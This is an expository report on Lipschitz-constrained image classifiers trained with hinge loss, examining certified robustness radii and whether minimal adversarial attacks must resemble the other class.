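# Lipschitz-constrained classifiers trained with hinge loss: must a successful adversarial attack look like the other class?

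## Adversarial examples and the three claims at issue

An adversarial example is a picture altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. One family of defences limits how fast the classifier's output can change as the picture changes (a Lipschitz constraint) and trains the classifier to keep its outputs for different classes well apart (hinge loss). A mathematical proof shows that sufficiently small alterations cannot change the label these classifiers give. Some researchers also claim that any alteration that does succeed must make the picture look something like a member of the other class. On this view, anyone attacking an eyeglasses detector would end up drawing glasses on a face or rubbing them out. How far these researchers are right depends on exactly what they are claiming.

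### Scores, distances and margins

In the simplest case, there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Most classifiers compute a number f(x), called the score, for the input x, and the sign of the score gives the predicted class. The inputs where the score is zero form the decision boundary. For example, if an image has only two pixels, a and b, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), the score might be 0.6a + 0.8b − 0.7. The image (0.9, 0.7) then scores 0.54 + 0.56 − 0.7 = 0.4, which is positive, so the predicted class is +1. The decision boundary is the line where 0.6a + 0.8b = 0.7.

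Distance between images here means L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Two images that differ by 0.3 in one pixel and 0.4 in another are 0.5 apart. This distance doesn't depend on what the images show. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 pixels. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 changes an image by a distance of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white changes it by 1.

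An adversarial perturbation is the change that an attacker adds to the input to get a different prediction, and the smallest one that works is the minimal adversarial perturbation. In the two-pixel example, it is a step of (−0.24, −0.32), which has length 0.4. This step brings the image to (0.66, 0.38), where the score is zero, and a slightly longer step in the same direction changes the label. No shorter step reaches a score of zero. The literature calls this an "attack" even when no one intends harm.

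The Lipschitz constant of a score is the smallest number L such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the score by more than L times d. If L is 1, moving an image by 0.3 changes its score by at most 0.3. If L is 100, a move of 0.01 can change the score by as much as 1. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance its input moves. The two-pixel score is 1-Lipschitz, since the square root of 0.6² + 0.8² is exactly 1. The constant belongs to the score, not the label. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks of this kind, the label jumps at the boundary, and a function that jumps is not Lipschitz.

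Training aims to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on an example. The hinge loss is max(0, m − y f(x)), where y is the true label and m is the margin, the smallest score on the correct side that gives zero loss. Suppose m is 1 and the two-pixel image belongs to class +1. Its score of 0.4 is on the correct side but below the margin, so its loss is 0.6. A score of −0.2 would give a loss of 1.2, and any score of at least 1, such as 1.3 or 13, would give a loss of zero.

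### How adversarial examples came to light

The systematic study of adversarial perturbations started with spam filters and malware detectors, which have always had opponents. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, work that dates from 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) described a simple attack that starts from a malicious sample and changes it in the direction that lowers the classifier's score fastest, while staying within a fixed distance of the original. They tried it on a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords. They allowed only additions, because an attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but cannot easily remove them. Against a linear support vector machine, a classifier with a flat boundary like the one in the two-pixel example, five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to evade detection.

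Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues also reported this weakness in deep image classifiers, independently, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and they gave adversarial examples their name. In their formulation, which matters most here, the attacker starts with an image and a wrong label and looks for the change with the smallest L2 length that makes the network return that label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser. This produced adversarial examples for every network and sample they tried. They got AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" by making changes that a viewer can hardly see.

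On MNIST, they trained a small network with two hidden layers that classified every training image correctly. Adversarial changes with an average root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Over 784 pixels, that is an L2 distance of about 1.6. They also tried random noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, which made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether the label survives, because the direction of the change also matters.

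If a tiny change in the input produces a big change in the output, the network must be amplifying it, which is why Szegedy and his co-authors already looked at Lipschitz bounds. Each layer of a deep network can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most some factor, which for the usual layers is no more than the largest singular value of the weight matrix. Multiplying these factors together gives an upper bound for the whole network. For AlexNet, they calculated a factor of 2.75 for the first layer and factors between 3.12 and 11 for the next seven. Leaving the normalisation layers aside, the product of all eight is close to 800,000, so the bound allows a change of one millionth in the input to become a change of 0.8 in the output.

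"Intriguing properties of neural networks" notes that a large upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant allows adversarial examples in principle but does not prove that they exist, since there may be no input that triggers the worst case in every layer at once. A small bound does rule them out. The paper briefly suggests penalising each layer's bound during training, and the networks discussed here developed from that idea.

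### The same small change under another name

A second reason to look for the smallest change that alters a classifier's output is to explain its decision to the person affected. If a bank's system rejects a loan application, a counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have had to be different for it to be approved, such as a salary €5,000 a year higher and one fewer outstanding loan. But suppose the system has also learned from past data that people with more pets tend to repay, and the applicant gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has. This is also a small change to the form that flips the decision, but it fools the bank rather than informing the applicant.

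The example comes from Freiesleben (2021), who tries in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* to work out how the two differ. Both fields use the same procedure, searching for an input that is close to the original but gets a different output. Sandra Wachter and her colleagues, who brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning, had called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) made the overlap precise in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. They proved that, for locally linear scores, Wachter's method for producing explanations and two popular attacks return identical results at certain settings. All three take the straight step to the boundary, like the (−0.24, −0.32) above.

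On Freiesleben's account, an adversarial example differs from a counterfactual in that the classifier must mislabel the altered input. A counterfactual can be labelled correctly, but it must be the closest input with a different prediction, whereas an adversarial example may lie a bit further out if it stays near enough for the attacker's purposes. Freiesleben supports the mislabelling condition with a thought experiment about a classifier that never errs. For a certain 3, the nearest input that this classifier labels differently might be a 9 that looks rather like that 3. The 9 is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier labels it correctly. A perfect classifier therefore has counterfactuals and no adversarial examples, so the two cannot be the same thing.

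When the inputs are images, the search nearly always finds mistakes. Freiesleben's explanation is that the training pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, and that pictures of different classes lie far apart in it. The nearest input with a different label is therefore very likely to be unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's label is a guess. If he is right, an image classifier whose nearest label-changing inputs made sense to a person would be an exception.

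### The claim, and its three parts

In *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021) train 1-Lipschitz networks with the hinge-KR loss, which adds to the hinge loss a term that pushes the average scores of the two classes apart. They write in the abstract that adversarial examples on these networks "visibly and meaningfully change the input" and so provide an explanation for the classification. Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that fooling the network *requires* changing the picture into something in between the two classes, and that attacks on it could therefore serve as counterfactual explanations.

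Their formal definition of an adversarial example is the nearest input whose score has the opposite sign, regardless of its true label. Freiesleben would call that a counterfactual, because in his sense an adversarial example must be misclassified. If the nearest input across the boundary really belonged to the other class, the network would be right about it. If it were so ambiguous that even careful people could not agree on it, it would have no correct label to get wrong. He would not count either case as an adversarial example. This report therefore uses the neutral term "successful attack" for any perturbation that changes the predicted class, however a person would label the result. At its strongest, the claim is that the smallest successful attack on these networks is no longer an error.

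The claim then comes apart into three:

1. The size claim: every successful attack must be large, in L2 distance.
2. The direction claim: the smallest successful attack moves the input toward the other class.
3. The appearance claim: the result of that attack looks like a member of the other class.

Serrurier and colleagues use all three claims in their argument. The first is about the size of an attack. They derive from the Lipschitz constraint that the absolute value of the score is never more than the distance to the boundary. The second is about direction. They propose that the smallest attack moves the input along the path it would take under an optimal transport plan, which pairs points of one class with points of the other so that the average distance moved is as small as possible. For the third, which is about appearance, they show pictures. Each claim can hold even if the next one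 fails.

On an imaginary flat map, all the members of class A are clustered around one point and all the members of class B around another, ten miles to the east. The classifier sensibly labels everything more than five miles east of A's center as B. It also labels everything more than two miles south of A's center as B, although that region contains no members of either class. The classifier makes no errors on members of either class, and a member of A has to move about two miles to change label. If two miles counts as far, the size claim holds. But the direction claim is false, because the shortest path out of A's territory runs due south and ends slightly farther from B's center than it began, in an empty region that resembles neither class.

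The next gap is between moving toward the other class and looking like it. Suppose an image of a 3 and an image of a 7 are an L2 distance of 10 apart, and the boundary point nearest the 3 lies on the straight line between them, 2 units from the 3. That is farther than the 1.6 units that were enough on average against the small MNIST network of 2013. The smallest attack moves the image straight toward the 7, so the direction claim holds exactly. But when the label flips, each pixel has moved only a fifth of the way to its value in the 7, and most people would call the result a 3 with a faint smear across it.

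The second and third claims concern only the smallest attack. Larger attacks can look different depending on how they are made, as Biggio and colleagues showed in an early demonstration. They twice altered an image of a 3 so that a linear support vector machine called it a 7, using the same classifier, starting image and limit on the total change in grey level. In the first run they only pushed the score down, and the result resembled a 7 only weakly. In the second they added a term to the attacker's objective that rewarded similarity to known members of the target class, and the result looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The appearance of a successful attack therefore depends partly on the attacker's method as well as on the network, and if the attacker was aiming for resemblance, finding it is no evidence that the network made it necessary.

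## What the Lipschitz constraint proves about the size of an attack

The size claim rests on a two-line proof. Suppose the score f is 1-Lipschitz and an attacker adds a change δ, with length ‖δ‖, to the input x. The constraint limits how far the score can move:

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖δ‖.

The predicted class changes only if the score reaches or crosses zero, which requires a change of at least |f(x)|. Because f is 1-Lipschitz, a perturbation δ changes the score by at most ‖δ‖, so any δ that changes the label must satisfy ‖δ‖ ≥ |f(x)|.

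The number |f(x)| is therefore a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change. The two-pixel image with a score of 0.4 has a certified radius of 0.4, which equals the length of the smallest attack on it. Computing the radius takes one run of the classifier. The guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, because the proof does not depend on how the attacker chose δ.

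If the Lipschitz constant is L instead of 1, the radius is |f(x)|/L, so the score alone does not determine the radius. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, scored the top class 10.2 points above the runner-up, yet a change of length 0.07 erased that lead. On the same picture, a 1-Lipschitz network had a lead of only about 0.34 but a guaranteed radius of 0.24.

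The number 1 is only a choice of units. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) points out that every ordinary network, meaning one built from standard layers without the attention layers discussed below, has some finite constant L. Dividing its output by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same decision boundary, the same accuracy and the same vulnerability to attack. However, L is unknown. Computing it exactly is NP-hard and in practice infeasible for a large network, and the easily computed upper bound, the product of the layers' constants, is usually far too high. With the bound of nearly 800,000 that Szegedy and his co-authors found for AlexNet, a lead of 10 points would guarantee protection only within a radius of less than one hundred-thousandth.

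### More than two classes

A classifier with many classes usually computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The certified radius depends on the gap between the top two scores and on which function is 1-Lipschitz. If the top two scores are 2.1 and 0.7, for example, the gap is 1.4.

If the whole list of scores is 1-Lipschitz, a change of length d in the input moves the list, treated as a point in space, by at most d. The attacker does best by splitting that movement evenly, lowering the winner and raising the runner-up by d/√2 each. This shrinks the gap by √2·d, so for a gap of 1.4 the radius is 1.4/√2 = 0.99. At that distance, both scores could have reached 1.4. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) gives the full proof.

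If we know only that each score separately is 1-Lipschitz, the winning score could fall by d while the runner-up rises by d. The gap can then shrink by 2d, so the radius is only 1.4/2 = 0.70.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a third way to calculate the radius. It treats the comparison between the predicted class and each other class as a separate two-class problem and takes the smallest of the resulting radii. If the difference between the two scores in the example were 1-Lipschitz, the radius would be 1.4. The same pair of scores can thus certify a radius of 0.70, 0.99 or 1.4.

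### Building a network with a known constant

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gave an enormous bound for AlexNet, but if every constant is at most 1, so is the product. A stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is therefore 1-Lipschitz at any depth. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short proof of the multiplication rule.

Most of the work of constraining the network is in its linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. Spectral normalization divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value, which makes the layer 1-Lipschitz. For example, singular values of 4, 1 and 0.4 become 1, 0.25 and 0.1.

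But the layer now shrinks most directions severely, and the shrinkage compounds across layers. If each of ten layers reduces a difference to 0.8 of its size, about a tenth of it remains. The network still satisfies the constraint, but its score changes far more slowly than the constraint allows, so the certified radius is much smaller than the true distance to the boundary.

Researchers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. A square orthogonal matrix W rotates or reflects its input without changing any distance. In symbols, WᵀW is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it was. There are several ways to keep the weights orthogonal while the network learns:

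- The Björck iteration starts from an ordinary matrix and repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each singular value s becomes s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.5 goes to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.
- The Cayley transform starts from a skew-symmetric matrix A, one that changes sign when its rows and columns trade places. Any square matrix minus its own transpose gives one. The matrix (I − A)⁻¹(I + A) is then always orthogonal.
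- The matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, also turns a skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one. In two dimensions, if the off-diagonal entries of A are −t and t, the result is a rotation by the angle t.

With the last two, the layer stays 1-Lipschitz whatever changes the optimiser makes to the parameters that determine A. The Björck iteration is only approximate if it stops early. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) ran two or three steps at a time during training and 15 or more at the end, to tighten the constraint before relying on it. An older approach adds a penalty to the loss for weights that are not orthogonal. This only brings the weights close to orthogonal, so the Lipschitz constant is never known exactly.

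Image networks mostly use convolutions, layers that slide one small grid of weights across the whole picture, and these are harder to make orthogonal. Li and colleagues found that the set of orthogonal convolutions is split into many disconnected pieces, at least 2(n + 1)² for a 2 × 2 grid and n channels, or 8,450 for 64 channels. Training moves in small steps and cannot jump between pieces, so it may get stuck in a bad one. They also showed that doubling the number of channels solves this for the family of convolutions they use, because a single connected piece of the larger space then contains the whole family.

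Hu and colleagues recently instead let the optimiser move only among orthogonal matrices. These form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices. An ordinary training step is straight, so it would leave the surface. Their method removes the part of the step that points off the surface, then uses the matrix exponential to follow the curve. Because the steps are small, the first few terms of the exponential's series are accurate enough. The small errors add up, so once per pass through the training data the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. They trained networks with one to two billion parameters this way, whereas most earlier certified systems had at most 32 million.

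They also dropped convolutions. They proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps the picture around at its edges preserves all distances only if it does nothing more than shift the picture and perhaps reverse its sign. Their network therefore uses plain shifts to mix neighbouring parts of the picture.

The obvious alternative, attention, is the central component of the transformers that now dominate language modelling, but its standard form is not Lipschitz. It compares the parts of the input by multiplying them with one another, then uses the results to weight those same parts. The rate at which the output can change therefore grows without limit as the input grows, and no constant L bounds it for every input. Researchers have built modified versions that are Lipschitz, for example by comparing parts through their distance instead of their product. According to Brau and colleagues,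 though, no transformer has yet achieved certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Why ReLU shrinks gradients

Activation functions between a network's linear layers allow it to compute something more complicated than a flat boundary. The usual choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, so the proof still holds, but using ReLU makes the certified radii needlessly small.

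The gradient of the score lists how fast the score changes with each pixel. Its length, the gradient norm, is the highest rate at which the score can change at a given image, and a score is 1-Lipschitz when this norm never exceeds 1. As the gradient passes back through the network, each 1-Lipschitz layer either preserves its length or shortens it. ReLU removes the part of the gradient that passes through any number it replaced with zero.

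For example, the absolute value |x| is 1-Lipschitz because its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. A small ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The weights are 1 and −1 in the first layer and 1 and 1 in the second, so each layer has a Lipschitz constant of √2. To make both layers 1-Lipschitz, we have to divide the weights in each by √2, and the network then computes |x|/2.

Now suppose a classifier should put every number more than 1 away from zero in class +1 and all the others in class −1. The input 3 is a distance of 2 from the boundary, and the score |x| − 1 certifies exactly that distance. The ReLU version has the same boundary, so it is no easier to attack, but it certifies a distance of only 1 because its slope is half as steep.

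Adding layers reduces the problem but cannot remove it. Anil and colleagues proved that if a network has 1-Lipschitz linear layers, activation functions like ReLU that act on each number separately and never decrease, and a gradient norm of 1 almost everywhere, then the whole function is linear. A network of this kind with a bent boundary must therefore have a gradient norm below 1 in part of the input space.

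Their remedy is an activation function called GroupSort, which divides the numbers in a layer into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the gradient norm. With groups of two, GroupSort outputs the larger number and then the smaller. Applied to x/√2 and −x/√2, it gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. A final layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 combines these into exactly |x|, and every layer is 1-Lipschitz.

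The difference also appears on real data. Anil and colleagues trained networks to push the average scores of real MNIST digits and computer-generated ones as far apart as the Lipschitz constraint allowed. A larger separation means the network is using more of its permitted slope. With ReLU and spectral normalization, the separation was 0.95. Orthogonal weights alone raised it to 1.40, sorting in pairs alone to 1.36, and both together to 2.16. In another test, they allowed a ReLU digit classifier a Lipschitz constant of 10, but the steepest slope they observed was closer to 8. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) reports the same pattern on simple curves, where constrained ReLU networks fitted less well than GroupSort networks and had Lipschitz constants well below 1.

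The theorem assumes that each layer replaces its input, so it does not rule out ReLU in residual layers, which add their result to the input. For a single number x, the residual layer x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, whose slope has size 1 on both sides of zero. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz score arbitrarily closely on a bounded set of inputs.

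### When the radius equals the true distance

The proof shows that a successful attack must be at least |f(x)| long, but the smallest one may be much longer. If the score drops by only half a unit for each unit of distance toward the boundary, a score of 0.4 certifies a distance of 0.4 although the boundary is 0.8 away. The certificate is tight (equal to the true distance) only if the score falls at the full rate of 1 all along the shortest path to the boundary.

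The function that does this everywhere is the signed distance, which is the distance from x to the decision boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves directly that it is always 1-Lipschitz. If two images a distance d apart have the same label, a route from the first to the boundary can go through the second, so their distances to the boundary differ by at most d. If they have different labels, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most d.

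The gradient of the signed distance has norm 1 almost everywhere and points directly away from the boundary or directly toward it. Béthune and colleagues note that the smallest attack is therefore a single step, −f(x) times the gradient at x. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the score is 0.4, so the step is (−0.24, −0.32), the same attack as before. An attacker doesn't need to search for this step, but that doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the step is still as long as the certificate requires.

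Trained networks can approximate a signed distance. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) learns one around a single class of data by training the network to tell members of the class from artificial points that fill the space around them. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) uses a network of only 330,000 parameters to learn the distance to the surface of a three-dimensional shape. For an image classifier, nobody can check the learned distance exactly, because the true distance to the boundary is hard to compute. The true distance lies between the certified radius and the length of the shortest known attack.

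Tightness also doesn't guarantee that the boundary is in a sensible place, because the Lipschitz constraint limits how steep the score is but not the shape of the boundary. Béthune and colleagues proved that, for practically any way of dividing inputs into two classes, some 1-Lipschitz score gives the same labels and has a gradient norm of 1 almost everywhere. They demonstrated this by training a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance to a very jagged snowflake curve.

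### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a correct value of the constant L, but computers round numbers and can underestimate L. The usual method for estimating a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a case where a program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. The error was in the program and better software can fix it, but the remaining gaps come from the theorem itself.

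First, a certified prediction may be wrong. If a network labels a picture of a cat "dog" with a high score, the certificate guarantees that it will also label slightly altered versions of the picture "dog". Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network both labels correctly and certifies at a stated radius.

The guarantee is also tied to L2 distance, which often differs from human judgement about what counts as a small change. If a white vertical bar, 20 pixels tall, moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 20 pixels turn from white to black and 20 from black to white. The L2 distance is √40, or about 6.3. Most people would hardly notice the shift, but it is about four times as large as the changes that fooled the small MNIST network of 2013. A small rotation also moves edges, so it can produce a large distance too. Recolouring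 can produce an even larger one. If 200 pixels of a car go from pure red to pure blue, two colour values change by 1 in each pixel, and the distance is 20.

Changes like these can lie far outside any certified radius, so the proof does not rule out that they change the label. If one does, it is a large attack in L2 distance, and the claim about size still holds. But the picture still shows the same bar or car and does not resemble another class, so a person may not consider the change large.

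The certificate carries over to some other distance measures, with some loss. If an attacker may change every pixel of an MNIST image by up to 0.036, the L2 distance is at most 28 × 0.036, or about 1, so a certified radius slightly above 1 covers all such attacks. The same reasoning also works if we use a different distance from the start, provided that we can bound the classifier's Lipschitz constant for that distance. Brau and colleagues mention a version for text that measures distance by the number of edits to a sentence.

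The proof uses only the length of δ, so it does not establish the direction claim. It rules out all sufficiently short changes in every direction, but does not determine where the boundary lies beyond that radius. On the imaginary map, a 1-Lipschitz score could certify the full two miles around A's centre, and the shortest way out would still run south.

Béthune and colleagues gave random labels to the photographs in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and trained a 1-Lipschitz network until it returned the assigned label 99.96% of the time. The pictures in each of these random classes have no common look, so no attack on the network could make a picture look like a member of another class. Yet all of the network's certificates are valid. If attacks on sensibly trained networks do resemble the other class, the constraint alone cannot be the reason, and the data and the loss must contribute.

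The proof also doesn't guarantee a large radius. Multiplying a 1-Lipschitz score by 0.001 keeps it 1-Lipschitz and leaves the labels and boundary unchanged, but makes each certified radius a thousand times smaller. The boundary may also run very close to the training images, in which case rescaling won't help. Certified radii are large only when scores are far from zero, and producing such scores is the role of the training loss.

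## What the hinge loss adds, and what it leaves undecided

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, encountered the problem of tiny certified radii in networks that label every pixel of a street scene with a class such as road, car or pedestrian. A Lipschitz-constrained network trained purely for accuracy labelled 92.07% of pixels correctly, close to the 94.41% that the same design achieved without the constraint. But its decisions were too brittle for useful certificates. Brau and colleagues call such a network "certifiable but useless". With a different setting in the loss, Massena and colleagues could guarantee that on average at least 81.80% of pixels would keep the correct label under any change of length 0.1.

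### How the margin moves the boundary

Suppose the margin m is 1 and three correctly classified training images have scores of 0.3, 1 and 4. Their hinge losses are 0.7, 0 and 0, so training can reduce only the first image's loss.

An unconstrained network can remove this loss by multiplying the weights of its last layer by ten. The scores become 3, 10 and 40, and the loss is zero. But the boundary hasn't moved and every attack that worked before still works, so a low hinge loss is no evidence of robustness without a constraint.

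In a 1-Lipschitz network, the score of an image never exceeds its distance to the boundary. If the first image lies 0.3 from the boundary, its score can be at most 0.3, and its loss can reach zero only if training moves the boundary to a distance of at least 1 from the image. Training can sometimes raise the score part of the way without moving the boundary. If the image is 0.6 from the boundary but scores 0.3 because the score changes at only half the permitted rate, training can double the rate and raise the score to 0.6. Raising it by the remaining 0.4 requires moving the boundary.

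This makes the hinge loss a direct measure of certified radii. With m = 1, an image whose loss is 0.7 has a certified radius of 0.3, and an image with zero loss has a radius of at least 1. If the average loss over the training set is 0.05, at most 10% of the training images can be misclassified or have a certified radius below 0.5, because each such image has a loss above 0.5.

With more than two classes, the loss applies to the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score. Brau and colleagues derive the right target for this gap from the certificate. To guarantee a radius ε, the gap has to be at least √2·L·ε. For a 1-Lipschitz network and a radius of 36/255, which is common in published comparisons, the gap only has to be 0.2.

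The results so far concern training images. For new images, Béthune and colleagues proved that the training loss of 1-Lipschitz scores converges to the loss on new data as the training set grows, and showed that this is not true of unconstrained networks. They also considered classifiers that abstain whenever the score is closer to zero than the margin m. The largest number of inputs that such classifiers can label in every possible combination is finite, which in principle limits how many examples they need to learn from. But for images of 28 × 28 pixels and a margin of 1, that number has more than 400 digits, so the theorem is little help in predicting how a real network will do on its test set.

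### Where the idea comes from

The link between margins and Lipschitz constants was known before the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks. Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004) worked it out in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* while extending the support vector machine to data that have only a distance defined between them, such as strings compared by the number of edits that turn one into the other. A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary that stays as far as possible from the training points. A flat boundary has no obvious meaning for strings, so von Luxburg and Bousquet needed another way to define a wide margin.

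Their formulation is the one above turned around. Instead of fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 and asking for scores of at least m, they ask for scores of at least 1 on the correct side and look for the function with the smallest Lipschitz constant L. If x is a training point and s is any point on the boundary, then f(s) = 0 and

1 ≤ |f(x) − f(s)| ≤ L · d(x, s),

where d is the distance. Every training point is therefore at least 1/L from the boundary, and making L smaller makes this guaranteed margin wider. The two formulations differ only in scale. If L is 4, dividing the score by 4 gives a 1-Lipschitz score with a margin of 0.25.

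For data that no reasonable function separates cleanly, they propose minimising the hinge loss plus λ times the Lipschitz constant, where the user picks λ. A larger λ gives a flatter score and lets more training points fall short of the margin or land on the wrong side. This is already the full method of combining hinge loss with Lipschitz control, without the neural network.

The resulting classifier depends heavily on which functions are allowed. If only linear functions are allowed, the solution is the support vector machine. If all Lipschitz functions are allowed, one solution is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives every input the label of the closest training example. These two can behave very differently away from the training data even though they minimise the same quantity. Von Luxburg and Bousquet recommend choosing a smaller family of functions to avoid overfitting. A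 neural network architecture is another such choice, so the loss and the constraint do not explain everything a trained network does.

### When every training point can reach the margin

The distance between the classes limits the margin m that a 1-Lipschitz score f can reach on every training point. Suppose x belongs to class +1 and z to class −1, and both reach the margin, so that f(x) ≥ m and f(z) ≤ −m. Their scores then differ by at least 2m. Since a 1-Lipschitz score cannot change by more than the distance between its inputs, x and z must lie at least 2m apart. All the training points can therefore reach the margin only if every pair from opposite classes is at least 2m apart.

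The condition is also sufficient, at least if the classifier can be any 1-Lipschitz function. Let the score of an input x be half of the distance to the nearest training point of class −1 minus the distance to the nearest training point of class +1. Moving x changes each distance by at most the length of the move, so half their difference also changes by at most that length, and the function is 1-Lipschitz. At a training point of class +1, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2m, so the score is at least m. By the same argument, the score at a training point of class −1 is at most −m.

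If the classes are ε apart, the abstaining classifiers of Béthune and colleagues can still reach perfect accuracy with a margin of m = ε/2, not m = ε as their paper remarks. With m = ε = 1, two points from opposite classes at a distance of 1 would need scores of 1 and −1, so the score would have to change twice as fast as the constraint permits.

Two points from opposite classes at a distance d less than 2m have a combined hinge loss of at least 2m − d. The network can divide this loss between them in different ways, and the division can reduce accuracy. For example, nine training points of class +1 might lie at one spot, with a single point of class −1 at a distance of 1.

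- With m = 0.5, scores of 0.5 for the nine and −0.5 for the one bring the loss to zero.
- With m = 0.6, the cheapest solution gives the nine their full 0.6 and leaves the single point at −0.4. All the labels are still correct, but the single point has a smaller certified radius.
- With m = 2, the cheapest solution gives the nine a score of 2 and the single point a score of 1, which is on the wrong side. The total loss is 3. Keeping the earlier scores of 0.5 and −0.5 would cost 15.

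In the last case, training gives up on one example in ten and quadruples the certified radius of the other nine compared with m = 0.5. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the application, which the loss function reflects only through the value of m.

### Accuracy against robustness

The network that memorised random labels shows that 1-Lipschitz networks can represent complicated boundaries. These networks used to have a reputation for being inaccurate, and Béthune and colleagues attribute much of that inaccuracy to the settings of the loss rather than to a limit on the boundaries they can represent.

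To test this, they trained small networks of about 400,000 parameters on CIFAR-10 with several losses, varying the settings of each. Settings that raised ordinary accuracy lowered accuracy under attack, and vice versa, so the results fell along a curve. With a well-chosen margin or equivalent setting, a small network reached 88.2% accuracy on held-out images without several of the usual aids to training.

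They also describe the two ends of the curve. The accurate end is the signed distance to the best possible boundary, which has the largest certificates of any maximally accurate classifier. The robust end is the score that is furthest on the correct side on average, counting wrong answers as negative. Béthune and colleagues proved that for some pairs of classes that do not overlap, this score classifies hardly better than chance.

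The claim that every successful attack must be large is true of these networks only to the extent that someone has chosen a setting that makes it true and accepted lower accuracy as a result.

### Cross-entropy and its temperature

Most image classifiers are trained with cross-entropy rather than hinge loss, as are many recent Lipschitz networks. For two classes, cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−τ·y·f(x))), where τ is a positive number that multiplies the score. Many software packages leave τ at 1. For the three earlier scores, the losses compare as follows.

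| Loss | Score 0.3 | Score 1 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, m = 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 10 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a higher score on the correct side always lowers it slightly. An unconstrained network that has every training label right therefore has no best solution, because multiplying all its scores by ten always lowers the loss. Béthune and colleagues proved that driving the loss toward zero in this way sends the Lipschitz constant to infinity. They observed the start of this growth on MNIST, where the largest singular value of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while accuracy on held-out images stayed at about 99%. A best solution does exist for a 1-Lipschitz network, because the constraint prevents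 it from scaling up its scores indefinitely.

The best solution then depends on τ. With τ = 10, an image that scores 1 adds almost nothing to the loss, so training concentrates on images that are on the wrong side of the boundary or very near it, which favours accuracy. With τ = 0.1, raising a score from 1 to 4 lowers the loss by 0.13, while raising one from 0.3 to 1 lowers it by only 0.03. Training then raises the average score, even if a few images end up misclassified. In a toy problem where each class consisted of one large and one small cluster, a network trained with a low τ treated the small clusters as noise, much like the single point in the nine-to-one example.

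Researchers call this setting the temperature, but the term can be confusing because Béthune and colleagues multiply the score by it, while Brau and colleagues divide by it. A high temperature therefore favours accuracy in the first paper and robustness in the second.

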